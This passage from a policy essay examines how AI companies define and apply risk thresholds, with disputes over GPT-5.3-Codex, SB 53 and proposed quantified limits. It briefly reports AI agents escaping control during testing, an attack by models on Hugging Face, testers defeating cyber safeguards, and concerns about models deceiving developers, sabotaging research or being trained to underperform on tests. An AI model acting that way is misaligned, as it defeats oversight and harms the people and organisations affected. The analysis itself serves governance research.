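Even a measurable tier leaves a company with choices. Martino Lena points out that when OpenAI tested what Astra could do, it counted refusals as successes, on the assumption that a model that declined to answer a dangerous question could have answered it.

How a company counts refusals can change a model's score substantially. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 25 wrong and refuses the other 15. It scores 60% if refusals count as failures, 71% if the company leaves them out and 75% if they count as successes. If a tier starts at 70%, the model falls below it under the first method and within it under the other two. OpenAI chose the most cautious method, but a company could choose another and still describe its tier as measurable.

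Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where companies make such choices, and that each company report what it decided at each point and why. This would make companies easier to compare. The AI Office would still need a way to decide which choices to reject, and the Code currently gives companies considerable discretion over how fully they justify the risks they accept.

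### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 began about five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and for the first time treated a model as High for cyberattacks.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the marks OpenAI had set on all three of its main cyber tests. In one test, which used simulated company networks, it succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI considered passing all three tests necessary for a High rating but not sufficient. It applied the safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model was High. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful about this distinction when he called it the first model that "hits ‘high’ for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

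Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that the release broke California's law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the argument. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with High cyber abilities, in case a model deceived its developers, sabotaged safety research or hid what it could do. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

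OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said in the system card that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53.

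OpenAI's reading makes some practical sense, because a model that is good at hacking but loses track of its plans would struggle to carry out a long campaign of sabotage. But OpenAI published this interpretation on the day of the release, in a note near the end of a long document. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before releasing the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote of the rule that "it doesn’t look ambiguous to me". An analysis by the California State Assembly lists Encode among the sponsors of SB 53, so it isn't a neutral party.

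OpenAI also used different burdens of proof for the two abilities. It treated the model as High for cyberattacks because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level. For long-range autonomy, it relied on having no evidence that the model had enough of it. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for this ability and was using proxy tests. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked the autonomy.

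In the system card, however, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex's performance on the simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The card also reported that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks through tens of hours of analysis. Both findings make it harder to be confident that the model couldn't have run a long, covert operation against OpenAI, though neither proves that it could.

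The missing safeguards mattered in practice. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of its Codex models for five months, but it checked the records only afterwards. It acknowledged that this couldn't prevent harm the way adequate safeguards for internal use would need to.

SB 53 doesn't settle who was right, because it has no rule for choosing between the meaning the company intended and the one an ordinary reader would find. A court would have to decide what the framework required before it could decide whether OpenAI had followed it. The law's good-faith exception covers misleading statements, so it could protect OpenAI's claim that it had complied, but it doesn't excuse a failure to follow the framework. If the court decided that OpenAI's note had materially changed the framework, OpenAI would also have had to publish the modified version and a justification within 30 days.

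OpenAI promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework, but it was still using the April 2025 version when it rated Astra in September 2026.

The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation, and it has since announced no finding about GPT-5.3-Codex. So companies still don't know whether they can defend themselves by arguing that their own wording is ambiguous.

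### A second allegation and a lawsuit

The Midas Project made another, simpler complaint in September about the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published for regulators in May. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI promised in the framework to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

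OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It said the newer document explains how its existing practices match legal requirements, so OpenAI could argue that its Preparedness ratings serve the same purpose as the tiers. That argument is stronger for cyberattacks, where OpenAI rated Astra, than for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't cover.

This allegation is much easier to check than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can search a system card for the tiers without having to decide what "autonomy" means. The maximum penalty depends on how violations are counted. It is $3 million if each release counts as one violation and $12 million if each missing tier counts separately.

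By then, California was already investigating OpenAI over its models' attack on Hugging Face in July. At the end of September, the attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena, which the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes as part of a formal investigation. OpenAI had originally opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

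California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies while assuring the public that it tested its models under close supervision. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

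OpenAI disputes the allegations. According to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*, the company says it has published technical reports, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the case.

The lawsuit suggests that regulators can act even when thresholds are vague. California can argue that OpenAI endangered the public or misled it about supervision without proving that a model crossed a capability threshold. Loosely worded thresholds may protect a company from the charge that it broke them, but it could still face a case about what it did. Such a case is more likely to come after an accident than before one, however, and companies wrote their thresholds to prevent accidents.

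Even with subpoenas, the attorney general has had trouble seeing the evidence. The complaint accuses OpenAI of responding mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Outside researchers, who can't issue subpoenas, have to rely on whatever the company chooses to share.

### What outside reviewers are allowed to see

Some companies share a lot with outside reviewers. When Anthropic introduced its Risk Reports in February 2026, it said that outside reviewers would, in certain circumstances, see them with few or no redactions. METR, reviewing that month's report with such access, spotted a miscounted survey answer that nobody could have found from the published summary alone.

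Reviewers can publish their disagreements with Anthropic's conclusions but can't overrule them, so they mainly influence the next report or decisions the company is willing to reopen.

Access to the models themselves also depends largely on the company. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic didn't let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. The commitment could greatly improve outsiders' access, but a company can usually withdraw access it granted voluntarily. The EU's power to run evaluations is valuable partly because it doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

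Good access helps reviewers check facts more than interpretations. OpenAI gave the AI Security Institute early access to GPT-5.3-Codex with some of its cyber safeguards switched on. After about ten hours of work, the institute had developed a general method for getting around them. With up to 200 attempts per request, it obtained forbidden help on about 78% of the requests OpenAI supplied.

OpenAI published this result in the system card but still concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It argued that such methods are hard to find and that its monitoring could catch people who used them. That may be right, but the institute had no say in what "sufficiently" meant. Even when outsiders can measure how often a safeguard fails, the company still decides how much failure it will accept.

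### Public ratings and change logs

Public ratings reach more readers than technical reviews do. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, grades companies on their safety practices in its AI Safety Index. Grades like these let customers and journalists compare companies quickly and can embarrass a company into publishing more.

The grades are much less useful for checking whether a particular model has crossed a threshold. Like the 2025 scores for twelve frameworks, they depend largely on what companies disclose, so a company can earn marks for a well-written rule and then apply it badly. If Anthropic followed the institute's advice and adopted numerical thresholds, its grade might rise at once, but whether its decisions improved would depend on the numbers it chose.

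Change logs give more specific evidence, because they show when a company changed a rule and how it explained the change. A reader can compare those dates with model release dates. Anthropic's log is especially useful because it includes reasons, some of them unflattering.

But a change log covers only changes to the text, and a company can change how it interprets a rule without editing it. OpenAI's new reading of its cyber safeguards appeared in the system card for one model, so someone comparing versions of the Preparedness Framework would have missed it. Anthropic likewise used the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 to reject the literal reading of its novel-weapons threshold, a month before it changed the policy. Anyone who wants to know what a threshold means in practice has to read the system cards as well as the framework.

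### How to check a threshold decision

A reader can check a system card in five steps. The example is OpenAI's decision on GPT-5.3-Codex and cyberattacks.

| Step | What to look for | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the rule | The exact wording and version in force on the release date, and any note in the card that reinterprets it | The April 2025 framework, plus a note that limits some safeguards to models with long-range autonomy |
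| 2. Find the baseline | What people could do without the model, and whether that includes rival models | The High level for cyberattacks states no baseline |
| 3. Examine the tests | The score that would cause concern, how hard the testers pushed the model, and what outsiders found | It passed all three main tests but solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in one of the outside tests |
| 4. Find the burden of proof | Whether the company had to show that the model had crossed the threshold or that it hadn't | "Cannot rule out" for cyberattacks, but no evidence of enough autonomy for the additional safeguards |
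| 5. Find who signed off | Who recommended the decision, who made it, and whether anyone outside the company could object | The Safety Advisory Group reviewed it, and under the framework the chief executive or a delegate has the final say |

It is best to save a copy of the framework on the day of the release, since the company may replace it later. A baseline or pass mark that the card doesn't mention may be in the framework or in an earlier card. If it isn't there either, the reader can't reproduce the decision and has to trust the company for part of it.

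Reviewers can also change one answer at a time and see whether the decision would still stand. If OpenAI had asked whether it could rule out long-range autonomy, as it did for cyberattacks, the answer would probably have been no, because it lacked robust tests. GPT-5.3-Codex would then have needed the additional safeguards even under OpenAI's own reading of its framework.

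## Writing thresholds that different readers would apply alike

A limit on the computing power used in training is the easiest threshold to apply consistently, because two people with the same records would almost always get the same answer. But better methods let developers build risky models with less computing power, so this limit is a poor guide to danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) contrasts it with a limit on risk itself, stated as a probability and an amount of harm. Aviation regulators can set such risk limits per flight hour because they have data on past failures and understand how aircraft fail. Nobody has comparable data for advanced AI. Most companies have therefore settled for capability thresholds, which are easier to measure than risk and are a better guide to danger than computing power.

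Companies could also use the same wording. METR (2025) has published a template framework that anyone can copy, based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice. But the decisions on biological weapons show that companies can use similar words and still reach different conclusions. More ambitious proposals would replace the words with a shared measurement, state the probabilities behind each judgment, or change who judges.

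### Putting a price on cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold at which every company would have to apply safeguards, and a shared way to measure whether a model has reached it. Companies could still set stricter thresholds.

For deliberate misuse, they start from expected harm, which they calculate separately for each kind of attack:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

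The harm that AI adds is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it, summed over all kinds of attack.

For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues use an outside estimate that cybercrime would cost the world about $500 billion a year without AI. They divide this sum among ten kinds of attack, from phishing to the sabotage of critical infrastructure. Then they estimate how many more attacks there would be if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, and how many of those would succeed.

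The estimate for phishing starts from an assumed 80 million attempts a year without AI and $10,000 of harm from each success. AI adds 20% more attempts, or 16 million, and 12% of those succeed. The additional harm is 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion. The additional harm from all ten kinds of attack totals $67.9 billion.

The limit is $1 billion, taken from California's definition of catastrophic risk. That is about 1.5% of $67.9 billion, so a company would have to cut the model's "exposure" to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access.

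Exposure depends on what share of attackers get access, how much of the model's ability they can use, how often they can use it and how often they escape detection. These shares are multiplied together, and any leakage is added. Suppose 10% of attackers get through the identity checks, and each of the other three shares is 50%. Exposure is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1.25%. Leakage of 0.2%, for example through stolen weights, would bring it to 1.45%, just within the limit, but leakage of 0.3% would put it over.

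The table shows the additional yearly harm under different kinds of access, for the central estimate of the cost of cybercrime and for both ends of its 90% range:

| Who can use the model | If cybercrime costs $100 billion | $500 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through the company's service | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
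| Anyone, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| The company's own staff only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

### Which conclusion survives

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that most of their inputs are guesses. The $500 billion total has outside support, but they chose the ten-way split to add up to that total. They also guessed how many attacks AI would add and how much each kind of access control would reduce exposure.

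They therefore make a strong claim only about unrestricted public access, which exceeds the $1 billion limit at both ends of the range. Their result for vetted users depends on guesses about how well the vetting works.

The calculation also leaves out AI's help to defenders. But even if defenders used AI to cancel out all the additional harm from common attacks such as phishing, more sophisticated attacks would still add about $18 billion in harm.

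Most of that $18 billion depends on Anterola and colleagues' doubtful assumption that 60% of the additional attacks on large companies would succeed. They base it on Mythos Preview completing 6 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a network without defenders. When they instead multiply estimated chances of success at each stage of an attack, they get 8.4%, which would lower the total for public access from $68 billion to about $52 billion.

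None of these changes alone brings the additional harm from public access below $1 billion, but combining the lowest estimate of cybercrime, full protection against common attacks and the 8.4% success rate reduces it to about $0.55 billion. But the total counts only additional attacks and omits AI's help with attacks that would have happened anyway. If those also succeeded at the higher rates assumed for AI-assisted attacks, the total would be about $164 billion. The conclusion about public access is therefore fairly robust but not certain.

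The $1 billion limit is harder to defend. California's figure refers to a single incident, whereas the calculation adds up a year of mostly small crimes. Since existing cybercrime totals $500 billion, the limit would rule out any product that increased that total by more than 0.2%, and would surely have ruled out email.

### A trigger that doesn't need the dollar figures

Anterola and colleagues propose a floor for cyberattacks based on a test called The Last Ones. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete the test at least some of the time. Every company would use the same software and the same budget of 100 million tokens. Higher levels would cover finding unknown flaws and attacking hardened targets. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have reached the lowest level in April 2026, although only OpenAI had a cyber threshold.

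Even this rule is less clear than it looks, because one lucky run can trigger it, which Anterola and colleagues meant to prevent. They require the lower end of a confidence range for the model's success rate to be above zero, but with the statistical method they chose, it is above zero whenever the model succeeds even once. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would have a 40% chance of triggering the rule in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50.

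Requiring the lower end to be above 5% would fix this, but the rule would then treat two models differently because of a single run. Mythos Preview's first result, 3 successes in 10, has a lower end of about 7%, while GPT-5.5's result, 2 in 10, has a lower end of about 3%.

### Why the method gives no number for biology

The same formula works in principle for biological weapons, with deaths in place of dollars. Experts can estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed and how many people they would kill. But they cannot check these estimates against records of real attacks, as researchers can for cybercrime, because there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times.

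Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. How much AI raises the overall chance therefore depends on which stage it helps with. In a simplified example with two stages, a group has an 80% chance of planning correctly and a 2% chance of completing the physical work, so its overall chance is 1.6%. Perfect advice on planning would raise that only to 2%, while help that raised the chance of completing the physical work to 20% would raise the overall chance to 16%.

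Current tests mostly measure knowledge and planning. Anterola and colleagues found no test that covers the whole chain, is still hard for the best models and has been checked by several organisations. Anthropic's trials with people come closest to covering the chain, but outsiders can't repeat them.

They therefore describe a floor for future use. Experts would estimate a model's effect on each stage, and a computer would run many simulations to reflect their uncertainty. The floor would apply if, for example, the 90th-percentile result was at least a doubling of the chance of success, mainly because the model helped with the hardest physical and practical stages. A one-in-ten chance of a doubling would then be enough. This would settle the burden of proof in advance, which most frameworks don't do. But companies have no number to apply until someone collects the estimates.

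### A speed limit for AI research

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues measure the pace of progress instead of harm. A model reaches their floor if it causes AI to improve at least five times as fast as the past trend for at least three months.

They chose these numbers to reconcile OpenAI's threshold with Anthropic's. Anthropic's standard is twice the normal pace for a year, which gives a company one extra year of progress. OpenAI's is five times the normal pace for "several months", which they take to mean three. A company at that pace makes 15 months of progress in three, so it also gains one extra year. Google's "substantially accelerating" is vague enough to fit these numbers.

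They measure the pace with the Epoch Capabilities Index. On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview scored 161 about 134 days later, a rate of about 44 points a year. The trend among earlier Claude models was about 16 points a year, so progress was about 2.7 times as fast as the trend, well below the floor.

But 2.7 is more than the doubling in Anthropic's own threshold, so Anthropic had to judge whether AI-assisted research had caused the jump. A company that followed only the common floor wouldn't have had to do this.

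The floor would also miss slower but longer accelerations. A company that progressed at four times the usual pace for a year would never reach the floor, even though it would gain three additional years of progress, three times as much as the floor is meant to catch. A limit on total additional progress would catch these accelerations.

The index can't show what caused a speed-up, so Anterola and colleagues suggest also looking at spending on computing and tests of research skill. They also argue that very fast progress might call for more safeguards whatever its cause, because defenders would have less time to prepare for each new model. If companies accepted that argument, they could drop the question of cause, which is one of the hardest for outsiders to answer.

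### Writing down the probabilities

Jackson and colleagues would keep expert judgment but make each part of it explicit. They propose Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of uncertain events with arrows showing how the events affect one another. The probabilities come from experts and data, and a computer updates all of them when new evidence arrives.

Here is an invented network for phishing:

| Question | Probability |
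|---|---|
| Can the model write expert-level phishing messages? | 60% |
| Will criminals adopt it widely? | 50% if it can, 10% if it can't |
| Will losses from phishing double within a year? | 40% if they do, 5% if they don't |

These figures give a 34% chance that criminals will adopt the model widely and a 17% chance that losses will double. If a test then shows that the model can write expert-level messages, the chance that losses will double rises to 22.5%. A company that had promised to act at 20% would now have to do so.

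A critic might think that wide adoption would bring a 30% chance of doubled losses, not 40%. The final figure would then be 17.5%, and the company wouldn't have to act. The two sides would still disagree, but they would know which number to investigate. If they argued instead about whether help is "meaningful", they might not discover that they disagree about criminals rather than the model.

Networks like this take a lot of work to build and maintain. Their builders have to decide what to include, interview experts systematically, and revise the numbers and structure as attackers change their methods. Data on AI-enabled attacks is scarce, and Jackson and colleagues warn that companies may exaggerate threats in industry reports to increase demand for security products. The results also can't be checked against a record of AI catastrophes, because none exists. Researchers have used such networks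 for other rare events, like collisions at sea, but Jackson and colleagues expect the first ones for AI to cover only a few important thresholds.

Two companies could still build different networks and reach opposite conclusions. The method would improve consistency most if companies shared a network, or at least published their own so that outsiders could change the numbers and see how the conclusions changed.

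### The same words with a different judge

Companies could also keep their vague wording and let someone else interpret it. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether that case is adequate. It suggests that auditors or standards organisations could do this on a voluntary basis until governments set up such a system. It also wants countries to agree on standards of evidence, so that developers don't benefit from operating where the standards are lowest.

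If a single judge ruled for every company, even "significantly help" could become fairly predictable, because each decision would serve as an example for the next. Courts have long given meaning to words like "reasonable" this way. But the judge would need deep access to the models and enough experts to assess them, and companies might have to wait for a ruling. The judge's mistakes would also affect every company.

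Several proposals from late 2026 would give governments a larger role. One of them, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), is unsigned and was public by 17 November, when the news outlet NOTUS linked to it in a newsletter. It proposes that US agencies and national laboratories define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set the safeguards for each level. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models and facilities. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks from AI in high-risk military and intelligence work could be liable for the resulting harm.

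This plan is modeled on how the US government classifies nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The comparison is more helpful for oversight than for measurement, because inspectors can identify and weigh nuclear material, whereas an AI model's danger depends on who uses it, with which tools and how hard testers push it. The plan leaves the agencies to define all the levels within six months, which is ambitious given that Anthropic has been revising its thresholds for three years. If the agencies chose words like "meaningful", the same examiners would at least interpret them for every company.

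In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, announced a plan based on six principles, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes a federal role in testing as part of the plan.

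Supporters of federal rules disagree about whether states should be able to add their own. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other advocacy groups in asking the Senate for binding standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, argues for a single federal law that overrides state rules, because differing state rules would be costly and confusing. A single law would make it easier for companies to apply thresholds alike, but if Congress set those thresholds too high, states could not impose lower ones.

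Some AI companies also support a larger government role. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for government safety standards and mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* favours common frameworks and stronger public institutions to test models before release. Anthropic has proposed a federal bill that would apply only to risks of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would effectively be the only agency able to stop a model, but it would still have to judge how likely such harm was.

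### False precision and worn-out tests

Numbers can give a false impression of accuracy. The 1.5% exposure limit sounds exact, but even if every guess about AI were right, it could be as low as 0.7% or as high as 7%, depending on the estimated cost of cybercrime. Anterola and colleagues haven't yet calculated how uncertainty in their other inputs affects the final figure. It would be safer to publish a range and base decisions only on conclusions that hold across most of it. Jackson and colleagues favour ranges for the same reason. A vague word like "significant" can hide just as much uncertainty as 1.5%, though, and it gives critics no number to correct.

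Companies might also train for the test. They usually do this to raise scores, but a company trying to stay below a danger threshold would want a lower score. It might train a model to do badly on The Last Ones while leaving its general hacking ability intact. It could also spread out its releases so that progress looked slower. Anterola and colleagues suggest that outside audits might be necessary if companies delayed releases for that reason. An independent body could also keep some versions of a test secret, but then other researchers couldn't check whether the test was any good.

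Tests also become less able to distinguish between models as the models improve. When Anterola and colleagues published their proposal in July 2026, The Last Ones could still separate the strongest models from slightly older ones. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into the AI Security Institute's much harder network in every run they finished. A model that can complete the easier attack may still need safeguards, so The Last Ones can still serve as the lowest level of the floor, but it no longer helps anyone decide which models need more than the minimum. The body in charge of the floor would have to keep adding harder tests and decide for each one what score was dangerous.

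### How much risk is acceptable

Better measurement doesn't determine how much risk a society should accept. If a model for vetted users is likely to add $320 million of harm a year, it passes if the limit is $1 billion and fails if the limit is $100 million. Two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about the limit. Someone who expects the model to speed up medical research might also accept more risk than someone who doesn't.

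Jackson and colleagues say defining intolerable risk is a societal problem, not a statistical one. They point out that most people exposed to AI-enabled attacks never chose the risk and have little influence over those who control it. The Frontier Model Forum also thinks setting risk limits will require developers and others to have difficult discussions about values.

This is a good reason for elected governments to set the limit, but it doesn't justify leaving the limit out. Companies already make the political choice whenever they decide that a model's help isn't "significant", and a number would let the public see what they had chosen.

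### A common floor or room to experiment

The strongest reason for a common minimum is competition. Suppose a company with strict filters loses 10% of its customers if its rival has no filters, but almost no customers if the rival has them too. Both companies might prefer that both use filters, but each has a reason to drop them if it expects the other to. Anterola and colleagues argue that vague thresholds make this worse, because a company with weaker rules can claim to keep much the same commitments as a stricter one. If every company had to meet the same minimum, none could win customers by going below it.

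Anthropic has tried to address this with promises about models that cross its threshold for automated research. The promises depend on its competitors. If Anthropic had such a model, or was about to, and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would delay development as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained. If it had strong evidence that all competitors with such models had strong safety measures, it would match or exceed those measures. But Anthropic expects that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether these conditions hold. Shared tests and outside audits could provide some of that information.

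A common floor could lead companies to treat the minimum as all they need to do, especially if it is looser than their existing rules, as the proposed floor for AI research may be. It could also make all companies repeat the same mistake. If governments had adopted Anthropic's first thresholds in 2023, every company might have had to apply strict safeguards to models that could copy themselves, a rule Anthropic dropped a year later. Anthropic has since found that fixed lists of safeguards for future models are "overly rigid". The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) takes a gradual approach. The institute works with companies on best practice that could later inform formal standards, but it doesn't seek to impose requirements.

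One company may respond to a lower level of danger than another, but because they use different tests, it is hard to learn which policy works better. Companies could use the same tests and publish the results while still trying different safeguards. They would lose some control over how they present their models but keep most of their freedom to experiment.
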